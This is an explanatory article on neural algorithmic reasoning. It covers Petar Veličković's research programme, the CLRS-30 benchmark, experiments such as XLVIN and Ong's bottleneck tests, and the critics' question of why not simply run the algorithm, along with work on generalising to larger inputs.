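# Criticisms of neural algorithmic reasoning and Petar Veličković's replies

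## What neural algorithmic reasoning sets out to do

Neural algorithmic reasoning (NAR) is a branch of machine learning that trains neural networks to carry out classical algorithms, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest path between two points. Training adjusts a network's weights until its own arithmetic does roughly what the algorithm would do, without calling a separate program. The purpose of this is not obvious, since a program of a few lines already sorts every list correctly and a trained network gets some lists wrong. A peer reviewer wrote of a paper by Petar Veličković, one of the field's founders, "I am just not sure that this research should even exist." Veličković quoted the remark in *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, and conceded that no network that learns to copy an algorithm will ever execute it better than the algorithm itself.

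Veličković is a Senior Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind and an Affiliated Lecturer at the University of Cambridge, according to a speaker biography for a British computing conference (CPHC, *Petar Veličković*, 2025). He came to machine learning from competitive programming. In 2021, he and his DeepMind colleague Charles Blundell set out neural algorithmic reasoning (NAR) as a research programme.

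*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021) begins by contrasting algorithms with neural networks. An algorithm has a precondition, which states what must be true of its input, and a postcondition, which states what will then be true of its output. For example, if a sorting program receives a finite list of integers in memory that it may modify, that memory will afterwards hold the same integers in ascending order, however long the list is. But an algorithm only accepts input in a fixed form. A shortest-path algorithm needs a graph with a number on every edge, so it cannot process a stream of noisy speed readings from cars. A neural network can take in such a stream and learn which parts of it matter, but nobody can guarantee that a network will sort every list of a given length, let alone every longer list.

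Veličković and Blundell saw two ways to combine the strengths of neural networks and classical algorithms. In the first, a network learns to call known algorithms as fixed external tools, which they described as very promising wherever a known algorithm fits the problem. NAR takes the second approach, in which a network learns to imitate an algorithm, ideally including its intermediate steps, so that later training can adapt the algorithm itself to the data.

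### The 2021 blueprint

Suppose we want to find the fastest route across a city from live traffic data. Let $x$ be the raw data and $y$ the routes that really were fastest. Dijkstra's algorithm, $A$, finds shortest paths, but it accepts only an abstract input $\bar{x}$, which here is a road map with a single travel time for each road. The blueprint has three steps.

1. Generate random road maps $\bar{x}$, run Dijkstra's algorithm on them to obtain the right answers $A(\bar{x})$, and train three networks in a chain so that $g(P(f(\bar{x}))) \approx A(\bar{x})$. The encoder $f$ turns each input number into a long vector, the processor $P$ imitates the steps of the algorithm on these vectors, and the decoder $g$ reads the answer out of them. No traffic data enter at this stage, and since a program supplies the answers, the supply of training examples is unlimited.
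2. Build a new encoder $\tilde{f}$, which takes in the raw traffic data and produces vectors of the size that $P$ expects, and a new decoder $\tilde{g}$, which turns the processor's vectors into the output that the application needs.
3. Put $\tilde{f}$ and $\tilde{g}$ in the places of $f$ and $g$, freeze the weights of $P$, and train the two new parts on real journeys until $\tilde{g}(P(\tilde{f}(x)))$ comes close to $y$. The processor works by matrix multiplication, so the training signal can pass back through it to the encoder even though its own weights stay fixed.

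Nobody has to reduce the state of a road to a single travel time, so the pipeline avoids what Veličković and Blundell call the algorithmic bottleneck. This is the information lost when people reduce rich data to the few numbers that a classical algorithm accepts.

The scheme depends on the processor still computing shortest paths when its vectors come from $\tilde{f}$. Freezing $P$ preserves its weights but does not keep the new vectors similar to those of the first step, and training in the third step compares only final answers. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the frozen processor still carries out Dijkstra's algorithm on real traffic. The traffic case was an illustration, and the working example that Veličković and Blundell described was XLVIN, a game-playing agent whose processor imitates value iteration, a classical planning algorithm.

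Veličković relaxed the blueprint slightly in his 2023 essay for The Gradient, making it optional to freeze the processor and allowing connections from encoder to decoder that bypass it, to handle whatever part of the task the algorithm cannot explain. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) still describes the standard system as having three parts: an encoder, a processor that simulates the algorithm's transitions, and a decoder that predicts the algorithm's next state.

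### Graph networks, alignment and hints

The processor is usually a graph neural network. Such a network keeps a vector for every node of a graph and updates all the vectors in rounds. In each round a small network $M$ computes a message along every edge, an aggregation rule merges the messages that arrive at a node, and another small network $U$ combines the result with the node's own vector. With the maximum as the aggregation rule, one round is

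$$h_i = U\big(z_i,\ \max_{j} M(z_i, z_j, e_{ij})\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the encoded state of node $i$, $e_{ij}$ describes the edge between $i$ and $j$, and $j$ runs over the neighbours of $i$. The same weights serve every node and every round, so the network can run on a graph of any size and for any number of rounds.

Breadth-first search shows why this structure suits algorithms. It finds every node reachable from a starting node by spreading outwards one link at a time. For example, a search could start at node 1 in a graph of five nodes with the links 1–2, 1–3, 2–4, 3–4 and 4–5. Each node holds a single bit, which is 1 if the node has been reached and 0 if it has not. *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (Veličković, Ying and colleagues, 2019) defines the update as setting a node's bit to 1 if that bit or any neighbour's bit is already 1.

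| Step | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Newly reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (the source) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 and 3, both from 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4, from 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5, from 4 |

Each row of bits is a hint, an intermediate state of the algorithm that serves as an extra training target. The final output is a pointer from every node to its parent, the node from which the search reached it. Node 4's parent could be either 2 or 3, since the search reached both one step earlier. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) describes a rule for this task: take the neighbour with the lowest index, which here is 2.

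For bits, "any neighbour is 1" is the same thing as the maximum over the neighbours. One round of message passing with a maximum therefore does the work of one row of the table, and the network has only a trivial step to learn, which it then repeats. A plain feed-forward network that takes in the whole graph at once would have to learn the entire loop. Choosing a network whose parts match the steps of the algorithm in this way is algorithmic alignment, an idea that Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, put into mathematical form. Suppose the network has $n$ modules, and the algorithm splits into $n$ steps such that putting each step in the place of its module reproduces the algorithm. Let $C_i$ be the number of examples from which module $i$ can learn its step to a given accuracy. The network then aligns with the algorithm at level $M$ if

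$$n \cdot \max_i C_i \le M.$$

A low $M$ means that every step is easy to learn, and Xu and colleagues proved that about $M$ examples are then enough to learn the whole task. Their proof assumes, among other simplifications, that the modules are trained one after another with correct labels for each. It also assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so it guarantees nothing about larger inputs. Graph networks align well with dynamic programming, the general method of solving a problem by combining solutions to its subproblems. In *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, Dudzik and Veličković (2022) credit this match with making graph networks the field's central tool.

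How well a network handles larger graphs can depend heavily on its aggregation rule. When the search is about to reach node 4, the bits of its neighbours are 1, 1 and 0. Their maximum is 1, their sum 2 and their mean two thirds. On a bigger graph, where a node may have 50 neighbours, the sum can rise to 50, and the mean can fall to 0.02 when only one neighbour has been reached. Such values may never have occurred in training, whereas the maximum is still 0 or 1. In the 2019 experiments, Veličković and colleagues trained networks on graphs of 20 nodes to run breadth-first search together with Bellman-Ford, a shortest-path algorithm that picks the best neighbour at every step. On graphs of 100 nodes, the version with a maximum chose the right predecessor on the shortest path for 89% of nodes, compared with 44% for the mean and 37% for the sum.

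Hints helped too, mainly on larger inputs. The same network with a maximum, trained on final answers alone, reached 79% on the 100-node graphs, whereas at the training size of 20 nodes the two ways of training had differed by about one percentage point. There is also a more basic reason to record intermediate states. Veličković told an interviewer from Zeta Alpha, a maker of AI search software, in August 2022 that every sorting algorithm computes the same function, and that only the intermediate states distinguish insertion sort from quicksort. Training a network only on inputs and outputs therefore does not favor one algorithm over the other.

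During training, the network predicts the next hint at every step, and its loss includes the errors on both the hints and the output. At test time it has no true hints and must feed its own predictions back in, so an early mistake can spread through the rest of the run. Hints constrain the network only on the training examples, and Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found networks that reproduce every training hint and still fail on some larger graphs.

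### The CLRS-30 benchmark

By 2020 every group in the field was testing its networks on data it had generated itself, which made results hard to compare. Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues introduced a common test, CLRS-30, in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022). It is named after the initials of Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. Veličković's team started with 94 algorithms and data structures from the book. They dropped NP-hard problems, for which they could not reliably generate correct answers at large sizes, and tasks with numerical outputs, which different networks represent in different ways. They also dropped standalone data structures and algorithms that must allocate extra memory while they run, such as merge sort. Thirty algorithms remained: twelve on graphs, four for sorting, three each for searching,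 dynamic programming and geometry, two greedy algorithms, two for matching strings and one divide-and-conquer method.

The benchmark represents every task as a graph. In sorting, each item in the list is a node, and the output is a pointer from each item to the one before it in sorted order. For the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the correct answer has 5 pointing to 4, 4 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 1, and 1 to itself. Each node also carries a number for its position, which is used to break ties. The designers shortened the hints so that a network can get from each one to the next in one round of message passing. For example, the textbook version of insertion sort steps backwards through the list to find the right slot, but the benchmark records only the slot, because a graph network can examine all the positions at once.

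The standard data set has 1,000 training examples per algorithm, all with 16 nodes, and in most cases 32 test examples with 64 nodes. In *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022) instead trained on freshly generated examples of mixed sizes up to 16 nodes, but kept 64 for the test. The test examples are deliberately larger. Veličković explained in the Zeta Alpha interview that fitting an algorithm means fitting it on all inputs, since a real algorithm does not fail when its input is four times as large. The test is lenient in one respect, because the true number of hints determines how many steps the processor runs, so the network does not have to work out when to stop.

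CLRS-30 uses micro-F1 scores, which for pointers equal the share of output elements that are correct. A score of 70% on sorting means that 70% of the items point to the right predecessor, not that the network sorted 70% of the lists. If errors were independent, a network with 98% of its pointers right would sort only about 27% of 64-item lists entirely correctly.

CLRS-30 also covers only the first step of the blueprint. All its inputs are clean and synthetic, and Veličković and colleagues wrote that the benchmark concerns learning the basic algorithms themselves. A high score would show that a processor imitates its algorithm well on abstract inputs, but not whether it is useful when paired with an encoder for raw data.

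### Promises and objections

The 2021 paper made three promises for the programme:

- Networks that mimic algorithms better would generalise as algorithms do, which Veličković and Blundell described as far beyond the machine learning of the time.
- Classical algorithms would run on raw, noisy data, or in their words "on inputs previously considered inaccessible to them".
- A network that had learned several algorithms could pick out what they have in common and so yield new ones, possibly more efficient than those of human computer scientists.

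Veličković and Blundell presented their blueprint as opinion, in a short paper with no new experiments. The blueprint doesn't provide the guarantees that make algorithms attractive, because the processor is still a network that learns from examples. Veličković acknowledged this to Zeta Alpha in 2022, when he called bringing symbolic reasoning into deep learning a dream and said he expected his systems to have the usual limitations of networks trained by gradient descent.

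Critics can object, as the reviewer did, that imitating an algorithm is of little use when one can run the original. They can point out that the trained networks fail on inputs larger than those they learned from, while the algorithm still works on them. They can also argue that a language model able to write a program, run it and read the result can already use the exact algorithm and doesn't need an imitation.

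## Is imitating an algorithm better than running it?

When a classical algorithm fits the task, running it is usually better than imitating it. Dijkstra's algorithm is provably correct and needs no training examples, while a neural processor trained to imitate it needs many and tends to run more slowly.

Neural networks are trained using gradients, which measure how a small change to each number inside the network would change the final error. If a network relies on a shortest-path program, the gradient through that program is usually zero, because a slightly longer travel time on one road usually leaves the chosen route unchanged. Training then gets no guidance, which seems like a reason to imitate the algorithm instead. But *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues, 2019) showed how to get a useful gradient from an unmodified solver by running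 it twice.

Suppose two routes really take 10 and 12 minutes, but a network that reads traffic data estimates the first at 13 minutes and the second at 12. The solver correctly picks the smaller number, which gives the wrong route. Write the estimates as $w = (13, 12)$ and the solver's choice as $y(w) = (0, 1)$, with a 1 for the chosen route. A simple loss $L$ has the slope $dL/dy = (-1, 1)$, since choosing the first route would reduce the error and choosing the second adds to it. The method shifts the estimates by $\lambda$ times this slope and runs the solver again. With $\lambda = 2$,

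$$w' = w + \lambda \frac{dL}{dy} = (11, 14), \qquad y(w') = (1, 0).$$

The gradient that the method passes back to the network is

$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\big[y(w) - y(w')\big] = \big(\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the network learns to lower its first estimate and raise its second.

Vlastelica and colleagues tried this with Dijkstra's algorithm on terrain maps from the computer game Warcraft II. Each tile has a hidden crossing cost, and the 10,000 training maps were labelled only with the cheapest path. The network estimated the costs, and Dijkstra's algorithm used them to find the path. According to Petersen's *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (2022), this does significantly better than a standard image network that predicts the path directly. An exact algorithm can already be part of a trainable network, so replacing it with NAR needs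 a further justification.

### The bottleneck argument

The reason that Veličković and Blundell gave in 2021 is the algorithmic bottleneck. Their argument has four premises:

1. Real data must be reduced to single numbers before a classical solver can use them.
2. The solver treats those numbers as exact.
3. Errors in the numbers therefore pass into the answer.
4. A processor that works on vectors does not have to reduce the data in this way, so it can avoid the problem.

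Their main example is a 1955 study by T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross of how much traffic a railway network could carry. Harris and Ross treated junctions as nodes and tracks as links, each with a single number for its capacity. They then looked for the network's bottleneck, the set of links with the smallest total capacity that separates one end from the other. This abstraction helped start decades of research on flows in networks. But they wrote that evaluating the capacities was "to a considerable extent, an art", and that even someone who knew the territory well had to rely on judgment. In the abstract of his talk *Reasoning on Natural Inputs*, Veličković draws the lesson that people may end up solving a different problem from the one they started with.

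The two routes are a small example of this. Given estimates of 13 and 12, the solver correctly picks the second route, yet the driver loses two minutes. A vector could hold more than the estimate of 13, such as that it came from one slow bus, or that traffic on that road clears after nine o'clock. With that information, a processor might still pick the first route.

The railway study is good evidence for the first premise, but it does not show whether the solver should be replaced. In Harris and Ross's study, people chose the numbers, and the method of Vlastelica and colleagues also replaces those people with a network. If that network can detect that the bus was unusually slow, it can output 10 instead of 13. The argument is stronger when there is too little data to learn good estimates, the case Veličković and Blundell stressed, or when the real problem differs slightly from the one the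 algorithm solves. For example, if travel times change during the journey, no single number per road is right. The fourth premise is a claim about how trained networks behave, so it has to be tested by experiment.

### XLVIN and value iteration

The evidence that Veličković and Blundell cited was XLVIN. Value iteration, the algorithm that its processor imitates, gives every state of a game a value by repeatedly applying

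$$V_{t+1}(s) = \max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_t(s') \Big).$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $P$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. An agent learning a new game usually knows neither $R$ nor $P$.

An earlier agent, ATreeC, builds a small tree of possible futures, predicts rewards and values as single numbers, and applies an update like the one above to these numbers. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners*, Deac, Veličković and colleagues (2021) also built a tree, but kept each state as a vector. They trained a graph network to imitate value iteration on random synthetic problems, froze it, and then passed the vectors through it. They matched the two agents' other settings and added a baseline that does no explicit planning and was trained with PPO, a standard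 method. All agents had very little data.

| Task | Recorded attempts for training | PPO | ATreeC | XLVIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 10 | 104.6 | 117.1 | 199.2 |
| Acrobot | 100 | −500.0 | −500.0 | −353.1 |
| MountainCar | 100 | −200.0 | −200.0 | −185.6 |
| LunarLander | 250 | 90.5 | 84.0 | 99.3 |

Higher scores are better, and −500 and −200 are the lowest possible scores on their tasks. XLVIN also stayed ahead of ATreeC on four Atari games during the first 500,000 steps of experience.

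Deac and colleagues tested the bottleneck more directly by adding random noise. With no noise, exact value iteration chose better actions than the learned processor, but the processor soon overtook it as the noise grew. The comparison isn't quite even, because independent errors spread over many entries of a vector can partly cancel out, unlike an error in a single number. The team also checked what the frozen processor computes, using small mazes where they knew the true values. A linear formula recovered those values from the processor's output with an $R^2$ near 1, compared with about 0.85 from its input vectors.

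These results do not show that the processor caused the higher scores. In *Probing the foundations of neural algorithmic reasoning*, a Cambridge undergraduate dissertation published as a technical report, Ong (2023) rebuilt XLVIN and trained each version 20 times on Acrobot. Under the original training procedure, there was no clear difference between XLVIN and the PPO baseline. With more training on each batch of data, XLVIN beat the baseline in about 80% of comparisons between runs. But XLVIN has more layers than that baseline, so Ong also compared it with a version that lacked only the learned processor. The full agent beat this version in 51% of comparisons and lost to a standard network from a public software library in 73%. Ong concluded that XLVIN's advantage on Acrobot was unlikely to come from NAR. The study did not cover Atari, where planning may matter more.

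### Blood vessels in the brain

*Dual Algorithmic Reasoning* (Numeroso, Bacciu and Veličković, 2023) is the other main piece of evidence, and it returned to the kind of problem that Harris and Ross had studied. The maximum flow is the most that can pass through a network from a source to a sink. The minimum cut is the set of links with the smallest total capacity whose removal separates the two. The maximum flow equals the capacity of the minimum cut, by a classical theorem, and mathematicians call such paired problems duals. Numeroso and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate Ford-Fulkerson, an algorithm for maximum flow. One processor finds a path with spare capacity and another updates the flow along it. The neural network also predicts the minimum cut, which gives it information about which links limit the flow.

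The networks were trained on graphs of 16 nodes and tested on graphs of 64. On the larger graphs, the best version identified every minimum cut correctly. Its average error in the total flow was 0.34, compared with 7.86 for the same network trained on maximum flow alone.

Numeroso and colleagues then applied the network to maps of blood vessels in the brain, each with two to six million vessels. The task is to classify each vessel as a capillary, a vein or an artery from its length, its curvature and the distance between its ends. Knowing a vessel's capacity would help a great deal, but the data don't include it, so nobody can run Ford-Fulkerson on them. The team froze the trained processors and fitted new encoders for the three measurements on one synthetic vessel map. They then ran a single step of the imitated algorithm on the real maps and gave the resulting vectors to an ordinary graph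 network as extra inputs.

The table gives the accuracy of their strongest classifier, averaged over the three vessel types so that the rare arteries count as much as the common capillaries. Node2Vec is a general method for learning node vectors from random walks on the graph.

| Extra inputs to the classifier | Map CD1-E-3 | Map CD1-E-2 | Map CD1-E-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 81.8% | 59.3% |
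| Node2Vec | 68.6% | 84.8% | 67.4% |
| Processor trained on flow only | 67.3% | 82.5% | 67.7% |
| Processor trained on flow and cut | 70.2% | 85.6% | 68.1% |

The processor trained on both problems gave the best result on every map, although it had never trained on the real maps. Node2Vec achieved most of the same gain on the last two maps, finishing less than one percentage point behind. With a simple linear classifier, Node2Vec did better on CD1-E-2, by 71.9% to 67.3%.

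This experiment supports the claim that a processor trained on small synthetic graphs can help with real data. It is weaker evidence on whether imitating the algorithm is better than running it, because the main comparisons include no maximum-flow solver working on estimated capacities. One step of Ford-Fulkerson also does not compute a maximum flow, so the processor may have helped by supplying useful features without solving the flow problem.

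### Ong's test of the bottleneck

Ong made the missing comparison on Warcraft maps. For each tile, the network had to predict the previous tile on the lowest-weight path from the top left corner. Every version of the network used the same image layers to process the map, followed by a module based on the Bellman-Ford algorithm. One form of the task accepted any lowest-weight path, and a harder form required the network to break ties by a fixed rule. Ong trained on 12 by 12 maps and tested on 12 by 12 and 18 by 18 maps, counting a map as correct only if every tile was right.

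The solver and the frozen learned processor both beat networks without an algorithmic module, but the processor did not substantially outperform the solver on either form of the task. The processor improved when Ong unfroze its weights and trained them on the maps. To test whether the earlier training on Bellman-Ford was still contributing anything, Ong also trained a graph network with random starting weights. This network did about as well as the unfrozen processor on the easier form of the task and substantially better on the harder one. The graph network helped because its structure suits shortest-path problems, and pre-training it to imitate the algorithm added nothing.

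Ong's explanation is that the ordinary solver runs only one copy of the algorithm. To test this, Ong ran many exact copies side by side, each with its own numbers. If $d_j$ is the list of distances to tile $j$, one for each copy, and $w_{ij}$ the list of costs for moving there from tile $i$, every step computes

$$d_j \leftarrow \min\big(d_j,\ \min_i\,(d_i + w_{ij})\big)$$

separately for each copy. A learned decoder then combines the results.

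In the route example, three copies might receive estimates of 13, 10 and 11 minutes for the first route, and all three might receive 12 for the second. Only the first copy would pick the wrong route. A decoder that averaged the times would compare 11.3 minutes with 12 and choose correctly. Averaging helps only if the copies make different errors, since three estimates of 13 would be no better than one. The copies can also serve different purposes. On the harder task, some of Ong's copies computed real path costs, while others seemed to encode each tile's position, which helps break ties.

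The parallel solver did better than every other module on the larger maps and matched the unfrozen processor at the training size. It trained over four times faster than the graph network with random starting weights, taking 11.4 seconds per pass through the data instead of 51.4. Each copy still gives exact results for the numbers it receives, but the learned decoder has no such guarantee. Ong noted that the results do not prove that graph networks succeed by running parallel copies themselves, and suggested training a processor to imitate several copies at once as a further test.

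Veličković, one of the originators of the 2021 argument, co-authored a shorter version of this work for a 2024 workshop. In *Parallelising Differentiable Algorithms Removes the Scalar Bottleneck*, Ong, Huszár and Veličković report that the solver had a bottleneck and that frozen processors did not relieve it. These results support the first three premises of the argument better than the fourth. The evidence comes from one synthetic task and one algorithm, but it is the most direct test of the argument so far.

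### Going beyond imitation

Some of Veličković's other replies do not depend on the bottleneck. In his 2023 essay, he described a system that configures computer networks, a task for which the usual solvers can be extremely slow. His team generated random configurations, worked out which requirements each one satisfied, and trained a graph network to go from requirements back to configurations. The graph network was over 490 times faster than the previous best method in some cases, and its configurations met more than 90% of the requirements on average. These results are a good reason to use a neural network when an engineer can check and repair its output, but they give little reason to use one if every requirement must hold.

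His essay also describes a problem in pure mathematics where an algorithm existed but needed information that was not available. A graph network built to match the algorithm's structure gave the best results, and its signals helped mathematicians find patterns that led to new theorems. As in Ong's experiment, the benefit came from algorithmic alignment.

A network can only do better than its target algorithm if it also learns from something else. Two projects from 2025 answer the objection this way, giving up exact imitation as the goal. Yu He and Ellen Vitercik's *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* builds on algorithms that use a problem's dual to find approximate solutions, which leave room for improvement because they need not be the best possible. *Tackling GNARLy Problems*, by Schutz and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning, in which a network can learn from rewards for good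 solutions without an algorithm to copy. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Requires a Clear Scope, Theoretical Foundations, and Empirical Rigor* (He, Nerem and colleagues, 2026) cites the first as a case where a model outperformed its target algorithm, and the second as work on discovering new algorithms from data.

### "Why not just run the algorithm?"

In a March 2026 preprint, He and twelve colleagues, several of whom have worked on NAR, want every paper in the field to answer "why not just run the algorithm?" with evidence that neither a classical solver nor a solver combined with a network is enough.

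They think the case for NAR is strongest where both algorithmic structure and learning from data matter. The inputs may be noisy or incomplete, or the goal may be hard to write down, as in chip design, where engineers weigh considerations that no formula captures. A network can also exploit regularities in the problems it is given, such as a delivery company's repeated trips within one region. They add that learned procedures run efficiently on graphics processors.

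They advise against NAR when a classical method is already efficient and its answers are easy to verify, or when a high-stakes use requires proof that an answer is valid or optimal. If the only aim is to pass gradients through an algorithm, they think methods like that of Vlastelica and colleagues may be more direct. If nobody needs a reusable procedure, an ordinary neural network may be enough. They also ask researchers to report running time, the resources used in training and outright failures, as well as solution quality.

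*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Must Explain When Neuralization Adds Value*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, is probably a later version of the same work, since its abstract makes the same proposals in similar terms. Veličković did not co-write the preprint but is thanked in its acknowledgements for feedback.

Ong's parallel solver isn't NAR under the preprint's definition, because the algorithm inside it is fixed. He and colleagues propose using the Warcraft maps to test whether a learned shortest-path processor can beat Vlastelica and colleagues' original method and its successors. They present this as an open question, five years after Veličković and Blundell argued that processors would have the advantage.

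## Do trained networks still execute the algorithm on larger inputs?

Veličković and his co-authors have themselves reported that trained networks lose accuracy on larger inputs. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (2023), which Veličković jointly supervised, Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues wrote that the performance of existing systems "significantly degrades" when test inputs are larger than training inputs.

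In the first CLRS-30 scores, accuracy fell steeply on larger inputs. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) lists a plain message-passing graph network at 96.6% on inputs of the training size, averaged over the thirty algorithms. At 64 nodes, the same kind of network averaged 45.0%, and the best of three early designs reached 50.8%.

A network can give correct answers on 16-node inputs by following a rule that only works at that size. CLRS-30's original data spaced the position numbers evenly between 0 and 1, so in string matching, the gap between neighbouring characters' position numbers was about four times as large in a 16-character input as in a 64-character one. Ibarz and colleagues warned that a network could base all its computations on the lengths it saw in training, so they replaced the evenly spaced numbers with random ones in increasing order.

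### Two repairs from Veličković's group

Ibarz and colleagues made several changes in 2022. Earlier networks had received the true hints half the time during training but not during testing, so the team made the network rely on its own predictions throughout training. Earlier versions also often gave two items the same predecessor when sorting, so the team added a decoder that steers the output towards a valid ordering.

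They also had the processor compute a vector for every pair of nodes. The Floyd-Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest distance $d_{ij}$ between every two nodes, shows why this helps. It repeatedly checks whether a detour through some node $k$ is shorter:

$$d_{ij} \leftarrow \min(d_{ij},\ d_{ik} + d_{kj}).$$

The intermediate results belong to pairs of nodes, so a network with vectors only for single nodes has no natural place to store them.

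Together the changes raised the average score at 64 nodes to 74.1%. The score for string matching rose from 3% to 49%, but sorting reached only 60%, below the 72% of an earlier network with a separate memory. Ibarz and colleagues then trained a single processor on all thirty algorithms, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. This processor matched the specialised networks on average.

Bevilacqua and colleagues' method, Hint-ReLIC, uses the fact that many different inputs lead an algorithm to the same next step. Bubble sort, for example, starts by comparing the first two items, so its first step is to swap 2 and 1 whether the list is 2, 1, 3 or 2, 1, 5, 3. For each training input, the researchers built another with extra items but the same next step, and trained the network to represent that step in the same way for both. They proved that a network which fully learns this invariance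 will also predict the same next step for both inputs. The proof does not guarantee that training achieves this invariance, or that the predicted step is correct.

They tested 17 of the 30 algorithms, including most of those with large drops. The table compares Hint-ReLIC with Ibarz and colleagues' network, which was trained with ordinary hints, and with a version trained only on final answers.

| Accuracy at 64 nodes | Ordinary hints | No hints | Hint-ReLIC |
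|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 32.1% | 68.5% | 95.2% |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5% | 57.6% | 76.8% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 46.5% | 40.8% | 72.2% |
| Binary search | 74.6% | 93.2% | 89.7% |
| Breadth-first search | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Average of all 17 | 78.9% | 83.2% | 93.0% |

Hint-ReLIC was a large improvement, but it relies on knowledge of the algorithm, because someone has to work out which additions to the input leave the next step unchanged. For bubble sort, these are items at the end of the list. For depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before turning back, they are nodes the search would try later.

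### Does copying the steps help?

On average, the network in the table did better without hints than with ordinary ones. Bevilacqua and colleagues think hints matter less because newer networks receive the original input again at every step. They cite Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, who observed in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) that this improves final answers. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova dropped hints in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning without Intermediate Supervision* (2023). Their network instead builds its own intermediate state for every edge and feeds it back in, according to Mohsenvand's *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026).

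FloydNet, a 2026 network that keeps a vector for every pair of nodes, gives mixed evidence on whether hints help. Hints raised its accuracy on depth-first search from 75% to 100% but lowered it on binary search from 94% to 25%. Hints clearly helped on six of the thirty tasks, and on nine others the version with hints ran out of memory. Yu and colleagues caution that the versions with hints had 8 layers, while those without had 32 to 80, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hints.

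Dropping hints also changes what the network learns. Without them, the four sorting tasks in CLRS-30 are practically the same task, so a high score shows that the network can sort but is no evidence that it runs heapsort.

A network trained with hints may still not follow the algorithm's steps. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained the standard CLRS-30 network on insertion sort with lists of 16 items. Its errors on the final answer fell quickly over 1,000 training steps, while its errors on the hints barely changed. When they applied the output decoder partway through each run, 32 of 64 lists decoded as fully sorted by step 4, although insertion sort needed at least 14 steps on every list. The network can compare all pairs of items at once, so it has little need to insert them one at a time. This is good evidence that the network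 was not carrying out insertion sort, although the test does not show what method it used instead, and the decoder was working on states that it normally never receives.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos also built a network with much less freedom to take a shortcut. Items exchange values only with their neighbours, each item's role in the algorithm must be one of six fixed states, and an ordinary comparison determines which of two neighbours is larger. Because much of the algorithm was built in, the network sorted every test list of 128 items correctly after training on lists of 16. But when the researchers removed one extra training signal, which marked the end of each insertion, the network failed on every list, even at 16 items.

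Their design follows *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), in which Rodionov and Prokhorenkova achieved perfect scores on larger inputs for several graph algorithms. A network with few possible states has few possible transitions, so a person can check each one and confirm that the network is correct on graphs of any size. This design needs hints because the network learns its states from them. Mohsenvand notes that without hints, it labelled only 79% of nodes correctly in breadth-first search on 64-node graphs.

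### Why larger inputs cause errors

Many networks, including the transformers behind language models, combine information with softmax attention. The network gives each item a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the best of $n$ items leads every rival by $\Delta$, its weight is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)e^{-\Delta}}.$$

With a lead of 5, the best item gets a weight of about 0.91 among 16 items but only 0.035 among 4,096, because the small weights of the other items add up. To keep the weight at 0.9, the lead would have to grow from about 4.9 with 16 items to 10.5 with 4,096.

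In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that a standard transformer with a fixed vocabulary cannot keep increasing the top item's score lead over the others as the input grows. Its scores stay within fixed limits, so every item's attention weight must shrink towards zero. They also trained a small attention network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 94.3% at 64 and 22.6% at 4,096. Sharpening the weights at test time raised the last figure to only 24.9%, and they called this remedy ad hoc.

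The theorem does not establish how large the input must be before the failure occurs. On a file of about 4,000 tokens, the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the language model Gemma 2B averaged 5.7 across its attention heads, each of which computes one set of weights over the tokens. A head with that gap can give no token more than about 7% of the weight. The largest gap was 14.8, at which a single token could still receive more than 99%.

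Dispersion cannot explain most of the early losses on CLRS-30. The message-passing network that fell from 96.6% to 45.0% took the maximum of its messages, an operation that does not disperse. Even the softmax network lost only about four points between 16 and 64 items.

Mohsenvand found another cause by retraining the softmax network and letting it pick the item with the highest score, which removes dispersion entirely. At 4,096 items, this raised accuracy from 17.6% to only 36.3%, because the scores contained small errors. These errors were a few thousandths of the full range and differed between types of item. Two items are rarely that close in a set of 16, so training did not correct the errors, but in a set of thousands the errors often change which item scores highest. Mohsenvand's own network counts how many rivals beat each item and picks the one that none beats. After training on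 sets of at most 16 items, it erred on at most 0.05% of sets, even when they held 16,384 items.

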